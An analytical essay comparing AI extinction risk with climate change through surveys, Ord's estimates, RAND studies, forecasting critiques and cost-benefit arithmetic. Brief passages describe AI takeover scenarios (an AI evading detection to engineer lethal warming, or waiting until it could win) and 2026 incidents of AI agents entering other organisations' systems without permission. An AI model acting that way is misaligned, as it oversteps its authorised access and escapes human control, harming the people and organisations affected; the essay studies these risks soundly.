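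Ipsos collected the 2026 responses between 14 May and 24 June, when tension in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices and western Europe was having heatwaves. AXA warned that such events may have influenced the answers, according to Infobae. The survey ended before the fires and droughts of July and August and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, either of which might have changed the ranking.

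Brice Teinturier of Ipsos says, according to L'ADN, that climate change's fall to second place doesn't mean people have stopped worrying about it, because a ranking forces them to choose between problems. An expert could be more worried about climate change than ever and still rank it lower than before.

### What worries them about AI?

AXA asked the people who had chosen AI what concerned them most. Among both the experts and the public, 34% named human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next, named by 28% of the experts and 30% of the public, followed by the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reached a decision. Among people under 35, jobs came first.

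Of the experts who chose AI, 62% therefore cited rights or jobs, and some of the rest cited opacity. Some respondents may have had human extinction in mind, but it isn't among the three leading reasons. The five-to-ten-year horizon also excludes much of the period that forecasters worry about. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment by 2035 but dismisses the risk of extinction could still rank AI first.

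The experts have little confidence in governments to handle either problem. Only 9% of those who chose AI thought the authorities were well prepared for it (3% in Europe), compared with 13% for climate change. According to L'ADN, 64% of AXA's experts and 70% of the public wanted a pause in AI research in 2023, but people can want a pause for reasons other than extinction risk, such as fear for their jobs.

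### Why does the World Economic Forum get the opposite order?

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, surveyed people in business, universities, government and civil society for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. It ran the survey in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 responses. Respondents considered 33 risks over three periods.

Each respondent named the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Extreme weather came third, with 8% of the answers, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth, with 4%. That 4% is only about 50 people, and the ninth-placed risk got 3%.

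For longer periods, respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the World Economic Forum ranked the averages. Over two years, extreme weather came fourth and AI 30th. Over ten years, extreme weather came first and AI fifth. AI rose more places between the two lists than any other risk.

AI ranked eighth for 2026 but 30th for the two years to 2028. Part of the reason must be that the World Economic Forum counted votes for 2026 and averaged ratings for 2028. Fifty people who think AI is the world's biggest immediate danger can put it eighth in a count of votes, but they hardly affect an average if most of the others consider it minor. The Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's dangers as fairly distant or think of them as part of something else, such as war or false information.

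The World Economic Forum's categories also make a direct comparison difficult, because "climate change" isn't one of the 33 risks. The Forum calls it a "structural force", a long-term shift that influences many risks. Its effects appear under headings such as extreme weather, shortages of food and water, and "critical change to Earth systems", which covers tipping points. AI also contributes to several risks, including false information, which ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth over two years.

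Adding these categories' scores together wouldn't show where climate change or AI as a whole would have ranked, because severity scores aren't shares of a total. A respondent who rates floods at 6 and droughts at 6 wouldn't necessarily rate climate change at 12.

"Critical change to Earth systems", the category closest to the worst climate scenarios, ranks 24th over two years and third over ten, a pattern similar to AI's. Respondents seem to see both tipping points and advanced AI as later dangers. The rankings don't show which is more urgent, because the Forum didn't ask when people would have to start acting.

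The Forum's respondents rated each risk separately, so they could lower one without raising another. Every environmental risk received a lower two-year severity score than in the previous survey, which the World Economic Forum describes as an absolute shift away from environmental concerns. Teinturier's defence of AXA's ranking was that climate change may have dropped a place without becoming less of a concern, but that wouldn't explain the Forum's results.

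Looking ten years ahead, however, respondents were gloomier about the environment than about anything else. The Forum asked them to rate the outlook in five areas on a scale from "calm" to "stormy", and defined "stormy" as "global catastrophic risks looming". Nearly three-quarters called the environmental outlook turbulent or stormy, and stormy was the most common answer. Technology had the highest share of people expecting calm or stability, at only 18%. This question was the closest the survey came to asking about catastrophe, but the Forum never defined a global catastrophe by a number of deaths, and "technology" covers much more than AI.

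The World Economic Forum's chapter on AI deals mostly with unemployment, the loss of purpose in people's lives and military mistakes. The Forum also calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies" and describes a gradual version in which people hand over one function after another. This resembles permanent disempowerment, but the chapter gives no probability for it.

### What does Allianz measure?

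For the *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026), Allianz Commercial surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories about business risks in October and November 2025, including Allianz customers, brokers and staff. Respondents named up to three risks that mattered most to an industry they knew well. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, AI second with 32% and climate change sixth with 19%.

AI had been tenth a year earlier, with 10%. The category was then called "New technologies" and mentioned AI only as an example. Some of the jump may come from renaming it "Artificial intelligence", which makes it easier for people worried about AI to find. But AI's share more than tripled in a year when businesses also adopted a great deal of AI, so the new name seems unlikely to explain all of the jump.

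Allianz also splits climate change in two. "Natural catastrophes", such as storms, floods and wildfires, came fifth with 21%, in addition to the 19% for "climate change", which Allianz defines by the physical, operational and financial effects of extreme weather. Together they could have reached as much as 40%, but some people probably chose both. If fewer than 8% of respondents did, a combined category would have beaten AI's 32%. (It would also include earthquakes, which have nothing to do with the climate.)

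AI ranked near the bottom over a short horizon in the Forum's survey, but second in Allianz's survey about the year ahead. So a shorter horizon doesn't always favour climate change, and the ranking also depends on whose losses count. The main dangers Allianz Commercial lists are that an AI system fails, breaks a new regulation or embarrasses the company in public. Any of these could easily lose a company money next year without being a global crisis.

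Respondents' main climate worry was interruption to their business, which 63% named, according to Allianz Commercial (2026). On AI, 44% of those asked thought it was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, while 19% thought the opposite, which suggests that respondents generally don't expect AI to kill them.

Allianz asked about extreme events, but on a corporate scale. Respondents thought the most plausible "black swan" (a rare and drastic surprise) within five years was a war that paralysed global supply chains.

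### Toby Ord's estimates

Extinction risk requires a different kind of comparison, and very few exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel nearly made one, but it grouped climate change with every other cause of catastrophe besides AI. Ord estimated the risks from AI and climate change separately.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his own estimates of the probability that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put AI that doesn't share human values at about 1 in 10 and climate change at about 1 in 1,000. He also put nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. His definition of existential catastrophe covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent dystopia, so his numbers are upper limits for extinction.

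His figure for AI combines two judgements. He thought there was roughly an even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century. If it does, a total of 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance that it ends in existential catastrophe:

1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Most of the disagreement with Ord is about the 1 in 5 chance he gives of catastrophe if such AI is developed. Many people now expect such AI within decades, but even certainty that it was coming would only double his overall figure, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. Someone who accepted his even odds of such AI arriving, but put the chance of catastrophe following at 1 in 500, would get 1 in 1,000 overall, the same as his figure for climate change. Ord supports his view partly by citing AI researchers' own concern, including the 2016 AI Impacts survey, so his estimate isn't fully independent of theirs.

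He looked for ways that climate change could make the whole planet uninhabitable, including a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans boil away. He found this very unlikely, and thought that people could probably survive somewhere even after ten degrees of warming or more. He kept his estimate of the risk at 1 in 1,000, rather than lower, because scientists might have missed something. He also argued that climate change could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by straining relations between great powers. For climate change, his table includes only direct damage, so it may understate how much solving the problem would help.

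Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. His ranking would hold even if his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low. The risks would then be about 3.3% and 0.3%, and AI would still be 11 times as dangerous. But a critic who thinks his 1 in 10 estimate for AI is a guess won't accept that a factor of three is wide enough.

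In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions paths and the highest values of climate sensitivity both looked less likely. AI systems trained on human writing seemed somewhat safer to him than the game-playing agents he had originally pictured, but companies had begun racing one another, which he saw as adding to the risk. He did not update his numerical estimates, so his 1 in 10 figure for AI predates ChatGPT.

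### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave an informal questionnaire to participants at its conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 19% from all causes, 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), 2% from engineered pandemics and 1% from nuclear war.

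Climate change wasn't on the list, so the survey can't show that participants considered AI more dangerous than climate change. The organisers may have thought climate change too unlikely to cause extinction, or may have preferred other subjects.

The survey shows how differently the participants thought about AI and more familiar dangers. Their median estimates were a 98% chance that wars would kill at least a million people by 2100, a 30% chance that they would kill a billion, and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction. For AI, the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. The participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

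Most of the people at the conference specialised in other dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, so they weren't exaggerating the importance of their own field. But people who attend a conference about the end of the world are more likely than most to expect it.

### RAND's assessments for the US government

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND, an American research organisation, produced it for the Department of Homeland Security after Congress called for an assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and separately defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

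RAND concluded that the four dangers people can influence most, including AI and climate change, were likely to grow over the next decade, while the dangers from asteroids and supervolcanoes would stay about the same. It didn't rank AI against climate change on a single scale of probability. It also treated AI partly as something that could worsen the other dangers, as some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did.

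RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to show that there was no plausible scenario in which AI killed everyone, and examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate as possible means. They didn't think nuclear war could plausibly kill everyone. They couldn't rule out the other two, but thought either would be immensely difficult, because the AI would need the goal of causing extinction and would have to gain control of physical systems, get human help or avoid detection, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

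In their climate scenario, AI causes factories to produce huge quantities of gases that trap heat thousands of times more effectively than carbon dioxide. The planet becomes too hot for people, as in climate researchers' worst scenarios, but because of these gases rather than burning coal and oil. Most people would presumably call that extinction by AI. The study gives no probability for any of these scenarios and doesn't assess ordinary climate change, so it doesn't rank the two risks either.

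The table lists all these comparisons. In the World Economic Forum's rows, extreme weather stands in for climate change.

| Source | Respondents | Question | Horizon | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA, experts | 4,345, mostly AXA staff | Top five of 20 risks by potential impact | 5–10 years | AI 1st, climate 2nd |
| AXA, public | 24,000 in 19 countries | Same | 5–10 years | Climate 1st, AI 2nd |
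| World Economic Forum | 1,302 from business, academia, government and elsewhere | Risk most likely to cause a global crisis | 2026 | Extreme weather 3rd, AI 8th |
| World Economic Forum | 1,105 of the same people | Severity of 33 risks, from 1 to 7 | 2 years | Extreme weather 4th, AI 30th |
| World Economic Forum | Same | Same | 10 years | Extreme weather 1st, AI 5th |
| Allianz Commercial | 3,338 customers, brokers, staff and others | Up to three main risks for an industry | Year ahead | AI 2nd, climate 6th |
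| Ord (2020) | Ord himself | Probability of existential catastrophe | 100 years | AI 1 in 10, climate 1 in 1,000 |
| Oxford survey (2008) | Conference participants | Probability of extinction | By 2100 | AI 5%, climate not asked |
| RAND (2024) | RAND researchers | Assessment of six catastrophic risks | Mainly the next decade | Both rising, no ranking |
| RAND (2025) | Three RAND researchers | Could AI cause extinction? | None | Not ruled out for AI, ordinary climate change not assessed |

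## Can estimates without a track record be trusted?

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, and no tested theory supports it, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. An estimate of the chance of extinction from climate change has the same weakness at its last step, from a much hotter planet to the death of everyone on it. But climate scientists can test most of the earlier steps, which AI researchers mostly can't do for their own estimates.

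In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this wasn't Anthropic's official view, and that he rated the risk from today's models as low. Hinton told the BBC that a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*. (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability of disaster from AI.)

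### How much can climate scientists check?

Projections of warming start from physics that scientists can test in a laboratory, such as how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. Thermometers and satellites show whether the planet is warming as expected. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for how actual greenhouse gas levels and other influences on the climate differed from what the modellers had assumed.

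There is less evidence about the later steps from warming to catastrophe. Agronomists can measure what heat does to maize, but no one has seen how a modern government would cope with 4°C of warming. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is therefore also a judgement, although he reviewed a lot of science before making it.

AI researchers also have measurements, mainly of what their systems can do. Forecasts of these abilities, such as when AI will win a mathematics medal, can be checked against what happens. But researchers have no theory for converting test scores into a probability that people lose control of AI, or for estimating how likely a loss of control would be to end in extinction.

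It is also harder with AI than with climate change to predict what would happen if nobody tried to reduce the risk. UNEP can compare projected warming under current policies with projected warming under stricter ones. A reader of a 2024 essay on AI forecasts pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them. Two forecasters who both put the risk at 5% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

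### Opinion, fault trees, models and analogy

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

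They informally rated each method on "rigour", meaning how well it uses the available evidence, and "uncertainty", meaning how well it deals with what nobody knows.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Examples of use by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | Asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | None for existential risk |
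| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Climate, asteroids, pandemics |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | Climate, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war |

Extrapolation means treating a future disaster as a larger version of past ones. It works tolerably for asteroids, but the choice of data and assumptions can change the estimate enormously. Beard and colleagues describe researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on flu and got estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million. For disasters without precedent, there may be nothing to extrapolate from. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, makes this point about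 the most severe catastrophes of every kind, which would include a climate catastrophe.

A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the failures that could produce it. Suppose extinction requires a dangerous AI, a failure to contain it and a way for it to kill everyone, and suppose the chances are 50%, 20% and 5%. If each is the chance given that the earlier steps have happened, the total is

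0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5%

I chose those numbers only because they are easy to multiply. Doubling all three raises the total eightfold, to 4%, so modest disagreements about each step become a large disagreement about the total. Treating related failures as independent can also make the total look too small. For example, a company that carelessly builds a dangerous system may also be careless about containing it. Bayesian networks handle such connections better than fault trees, but someone has to supply a probability for each connection, and for AI that again means asking people for their opinions.

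Scientific models get the best ratings in the table, but most of them, including the IPCC's, weren't designed to study catastrophes. A catastrophic result therefore appears as an outlier, and researchers disagree about whether it reflects a real danger or a fault in the model.

The remaining option is to rely on opinion. Asking many people helps if some guess too high and others too low, but it does little to correct a mistake they share. Structured discussion makes experts explain their reasoning and consider other people's, though some may give way just to preserve a consensus. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured discussion for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and MIT's Delphi study have since used it, but hardly anyone in the tournament changed their mind.

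They also recommended copying the IPCC, which reports its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability. A climate scientist can call an outcome likely and add that the evidence is weak. AI surveys usually report the 5% without any indication of how much evidence supports it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should ignore these estimates. Narayanan objects to putting a probability on extinction and then basing policy on it. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and says he is glad people are researching them.

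In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to point to a reference class, a set of similar past events, such as the millions of accidents that car insurers can count. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but they say none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it.

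The forecaster could instead work from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can infer how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI have tried to work out how much computing power a human-level system needs by comparing it with the brain. Even if that comparison is right, they can't use it to tell whether people could control such a system.

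A forecaster who can't base an estimate on similar past events or a theory has to ask people to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor object that experts who have all thought hard about the subject still disagree wildly. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters estimated 1% or less.

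Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The new preface says today's estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. It doesn't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. They object only to forecasts of existential risk, and want policymakers to know that these forecasts don't come from a validated method.

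This objection also applies to any precise probability of extinction from climate change. But it weakens the case for cutting emissions much less, because that case can rest on heat deaths, floods and lost harvests, which people can already count. A law that restricts AI only to prevent extinction can't draw on such evidence.

### Could a track record expose a bad forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no record of successful forecasts could establish who is right about extinction. If forecaster F always gives an event's true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, then G overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

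The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Only a fraction ε = 0.01 of the questions are about events rare enough for G to get wrong. On those, F's expected score is better by an amount of order ε, using the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. Averaged over all the questions, F's lead is therefore only of order ε². Luck makes the average of N scores vary by roughly √(0.1/N), which has to be smaller than the lead before anyone can see it. So

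N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions

With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

That conclusion is too strong. Someone looking for errors about rare events wouldn't bury them among a hundred times as many ordinary questions. She could give G 300 questions about unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. G would say 1% every time, and so expect about three of them to happen. Almost certainly none would, and if G's 1% were right, the chance of that would be only

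0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A few hundred well-chosen questions could catch a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but the tournament's 38 resolved questions could not. The lack of a reference class remains a problem even if the statistical argument fails, because a forecaster who passed the test on dam failures and volcanic eruptions might still have no idea what a superintelligent machine would do.

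Their argument about incentives is better. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, while saying 1% about something nearly impossible barely hurts the score. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has good reason to round up.

### Can governments do without a number?

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether companies may build more powerful systems. If it lets them go ahead without any checks, it is acting much as it would if it thought the danger negligible. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends probabilities for rare and unprecedented events and says they can be useful for policy. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and has an obvious interest in forecasts, but it is hard to dispute the paper's point that they make it possible to see who keeps being right about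 AI progress. That can't be done with officials who say only that the risk is "serious", because no outcome would prove them wrong.

Aryeh Englander challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, he asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, but thought the same policies should also work if the danger is high.

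Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, and that opponents of restrictions don't have the same burden. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It also works badly for a disaster that can't be undone, and they concede in their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk "it may be too late". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened. They would rather governments made society more resilient.

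Governments already rely on judgement about events without precedent. Nuclear-armed states plan for a nuclear war with each other, which has never happened. Climate policy also relies on such judgement. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, because models couldn't settle the question, and found the specialists "exceedingly uncertain". The IPCC still used later expert judgements of this kind in its Sixth Assessment projections of very rapid ice loss, but labelled those projections low confidence.

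But those specialists can at least measure ice and study earlier periods when it melted. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were in an even better position in 1942, when they feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it couldn't. It recommends the same discipline for AI, but AI researchers have no equation that would settle the matter.

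These comparisons justify using judgement when nothing better is available, but they don't show that any particular figure is right. A minister can avoid choosing a figure by asking whether a policy makes sense at both a 0.1% and a 10% risk. Similarly, the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

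### What does an answer of 5% mean?

The form of a question can change experts' answers even when the subject is familiar to them. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a patient was to harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale offered more small numbers. Teaching them how to make such judgements didn't remove the effect.

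In the 2023 study of extinction forecasts, giving people examples of rare events and asking them to answer in a "1 in X" format lowered their estimates of the risk almost a millionfold. That shift would turn an estimate of 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI researchers work with probabilities, though, and might be less affected.

The examples may distort the answers too, because a person who has just read the odds of being killed by lightning may assume that the researcher wants a similar number. Questioning can also push estimates up. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. Several disputed that this could ever happen. After he asked them for a fundamental reason why not and had them imagine such a disease, only one still called it impossible.

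A median of 5% shows that the typical AI researcher wouldn't dismiss extinction or permanent disempowerment when asked in this way. The figure isn't reliable enough to distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance, so multiplying it by eight billion lives wouldn't give a meaningful result.

The problem is less serious when one person estimates both risks in the same format. Ord estimated the risk from AI to be a hundred times the risk from climate change. If his way of expressing small chances inflated both figures by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change. It would be much worse to compare the AI researchers' 5% with Schlosser's "very low, if not zero" for climate change, since he wasn't answering their question and didn't give a number.

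Even a careful model can produce very different headline figures. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the probability of each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and you think the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the average risk is about 21%, but there is a 75% chance that the risk is below 1%.

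Bates prefers to emphasise the likelihood that the risk is low. But 21% is the right figure in this example for a person who has to act today, because it is the overall chance given what she knows. The spread matters because research that settled either step could show that she was nearly safe or in serious danger, so that research might be worth paying for before she does anything drastic.

### Are the 2026 incidents evidence?

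In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that such cases are relevant to the fear of losing control because an AI can take dangerous or illegal steps towards a goal that people gave it.

The incidents don't measure the risk of extinction, since they don't show that an AI could kill everyone or would keep going if people tried to stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blames the people in charge, saying they encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic said that badly configured test environments contributed to its incidents and that it had deliberately switched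 off normal safeguards. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about systems in ordinary use, but this is only partly reassuring, because human carelessness is one way control could fail.

Bayes' rule shows why people can still disagree widely after seeing the same news. It multiplies a person's earlier odds by how much more likely the news would be if the danger were real than if it were not. If two people agree that these incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, someone who started at 5% should move to about 9.5%, and someone who started at 0.1% should move to about 0.2%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost 50.

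A longer record of smaller AI accidents might eventually help people judge these estimates. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, much as astronomers count small asteroids to learn about large ones. But small AI disasters are a guide to large ones only if they have similar causes. An AI that waited to attack people until it could win would cause no smaller disasters first.

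## How do probability, severity and timing become a priority?

If priority depended only on expected deaths, AI and climate change would rank close together, and their order would depend on which extinction forecast one accepted. Methods that also count future generations, existing spending or the harm from delay can change that order. They can't correct a bad probability estimate, but they show how high the probability would have to be to change a decision, which is often easier to judge than the probability itself.

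### Expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people counts the same as ten certain deaths.

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, projected about 83 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C. Dividing by the 8.2 billion people alive today gives the chance of extinction at which AI would match that toll:

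83 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.0%

If the chance of AI killing everyone by 2100 is above 1%, expected deaths from AI exceed those from climate change. Using Bressler's lower projection of 9 million climate deaths at 2.4°C, the threshold falls to 0.11%. The table uses the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

| Forecasters | Chance of AI extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths from AI | Against 83 million climate deaths | Against 9 million |
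|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 31 million | Climate change is worse | AI is worse |
| AI experts | 3% | 246 million | AI is worse | AI is worse |

The ranking of AI extinction risk and climate change depends on how hot the planet will get if you trust the superforecasters, but not if you trust the experts.

UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming under current policies, which lies between Bressler's two paths. A straight line between his projections gives about 26 million deaths at 2.8°C and a break-even point of 0.32%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The death estimate is rough and probably too high for exactly 2.8°C, because deaths in Bressler's model rise slowly at first and then steeply, from around 100,000 a year below 2°C to more than four million a year at 4°C. For the same reason, an unexpectedly hot century would add many more deaths than an unexpectedly cool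 one would prevent.

### What do these figures leave out?

Bressler counts only deaths from temperature, and he admits that his estimate could "be a vast underestimate", according to SciTechDaily.

The AI figures leave out catastrophes that humanity survives. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Subtracting their 0.38% for extinction leaves 1.75% for smaller catastrophes. If each of those killed exactly a tenth of humanity, they would add 14 million expected deaths, for a total of about 45 million. The same calculation for the experts adds 74 million. Subtracting medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid, but the adjustment is clearly too big to ignore.

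Counting expected deaths also leaves out harms that don't kill anyone, such as a family losing its farm to drought or a worker losing a job to software. It would even leave out permanent human disempowerment, in which machines took control and nobody died, though most people would call that one of the worst things that could happen.

Counting lost years of life instead of deaths would make AI look worse relative to climate change, because heat kills mostly old people, while extinction would kill everyone, including small children.

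### Future generations

Unlike the deaths of 83 million people over eighty years, extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), makes a modest allowance for future generations by counting one, as large as today's population. It values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the loss from extinction triples. That lowers the break-even point for AI from 1.0% to 0.34%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% would put AI ahead of climate change even on the 4.1°C path.

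Counting a thousand generations lowers the break-even point to about 0.0005%, and the 83 million deaths then hardly affect the comparison. But climate change must then also be judged by its chance of ending humanity, so the comparison depends on estimates like Ord's, which are 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change.

Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also object that the argument "overshoots". If a thousand trillion future lives count fully, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth a million lives today. A government that believed this would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which no electorate would accept.

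Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need the argument anyway. They take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over a century, and combine them into a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% a decade:

1 − (1 − 0.0185)¹⁰ ≈ 17%

An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. That would justify a lot of spending even if we gave no weight to future people. But more than half of the total risk comes from Ord's estimate for AI, so the conclusion depends heavily on his judgement. It also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over ten decades, which is another guess.

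### What does cost-benefit analysis recommend?

Cost-benefit analysis puts costs and benefits into money and favours a policy if the benefits are larger. Economists count later benefits for less than immediate ones, which they call discounting. At a discount rate r, a loss of D that happens t years from now has a present value of

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

A loss of $100 in 2100 is worth about $48 today at a discount rate of 1%, and $5.50 at 4%. One reason to discount is that people in the future will probably be richer, so each dollar will matter less to them. A more controversial reason is "pure time preference", which means giving people's welfare less weight simply because it is in the future.

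The choice of discount rate can by itself determine what a climate analysis recommends. The British government's 2006 *Stern Review*, which called for sharp and immediate cuts in emissions, used a rate of pure time preference close to zero. The economist William Nordhaus argued in a reply, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), that the review's recommendations depended decisively on its assumptions about discounting.

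Discounting also affects the comparison with AI, because the dates differ. Bressler's annual death toll reaches 4.6 million only at the end of the century. At 4%, a death in 2100 counts for about a twentieth of a death today, while a death in 2045 counts for nearly half. If dangerous AI is likely by the 2040s, discounting makes AI look worse relative to climate change. (It also shrinks the value of distant generations to almost nothing, so nobody can consistently use both arguments for putting AI first.)

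For climate change, economists estimate the "social cost of carbon", the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler added deaths from temperature to Nordhaus's standard model, DICE, and the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 rose from $37 to $258. The best policy in the model changed from gradual cuts starting in 2050 to eliminating emissions by 2050. His estimates range widely, from −$69 to $545. He told State of the Planet (2021), Columbia University's climate news site, that the result is an update to the model and not necessarily a prescription.

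Jones applies similar reasoning to AI. He observes that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. He then estimates the share of income, s, that society should spend:

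s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

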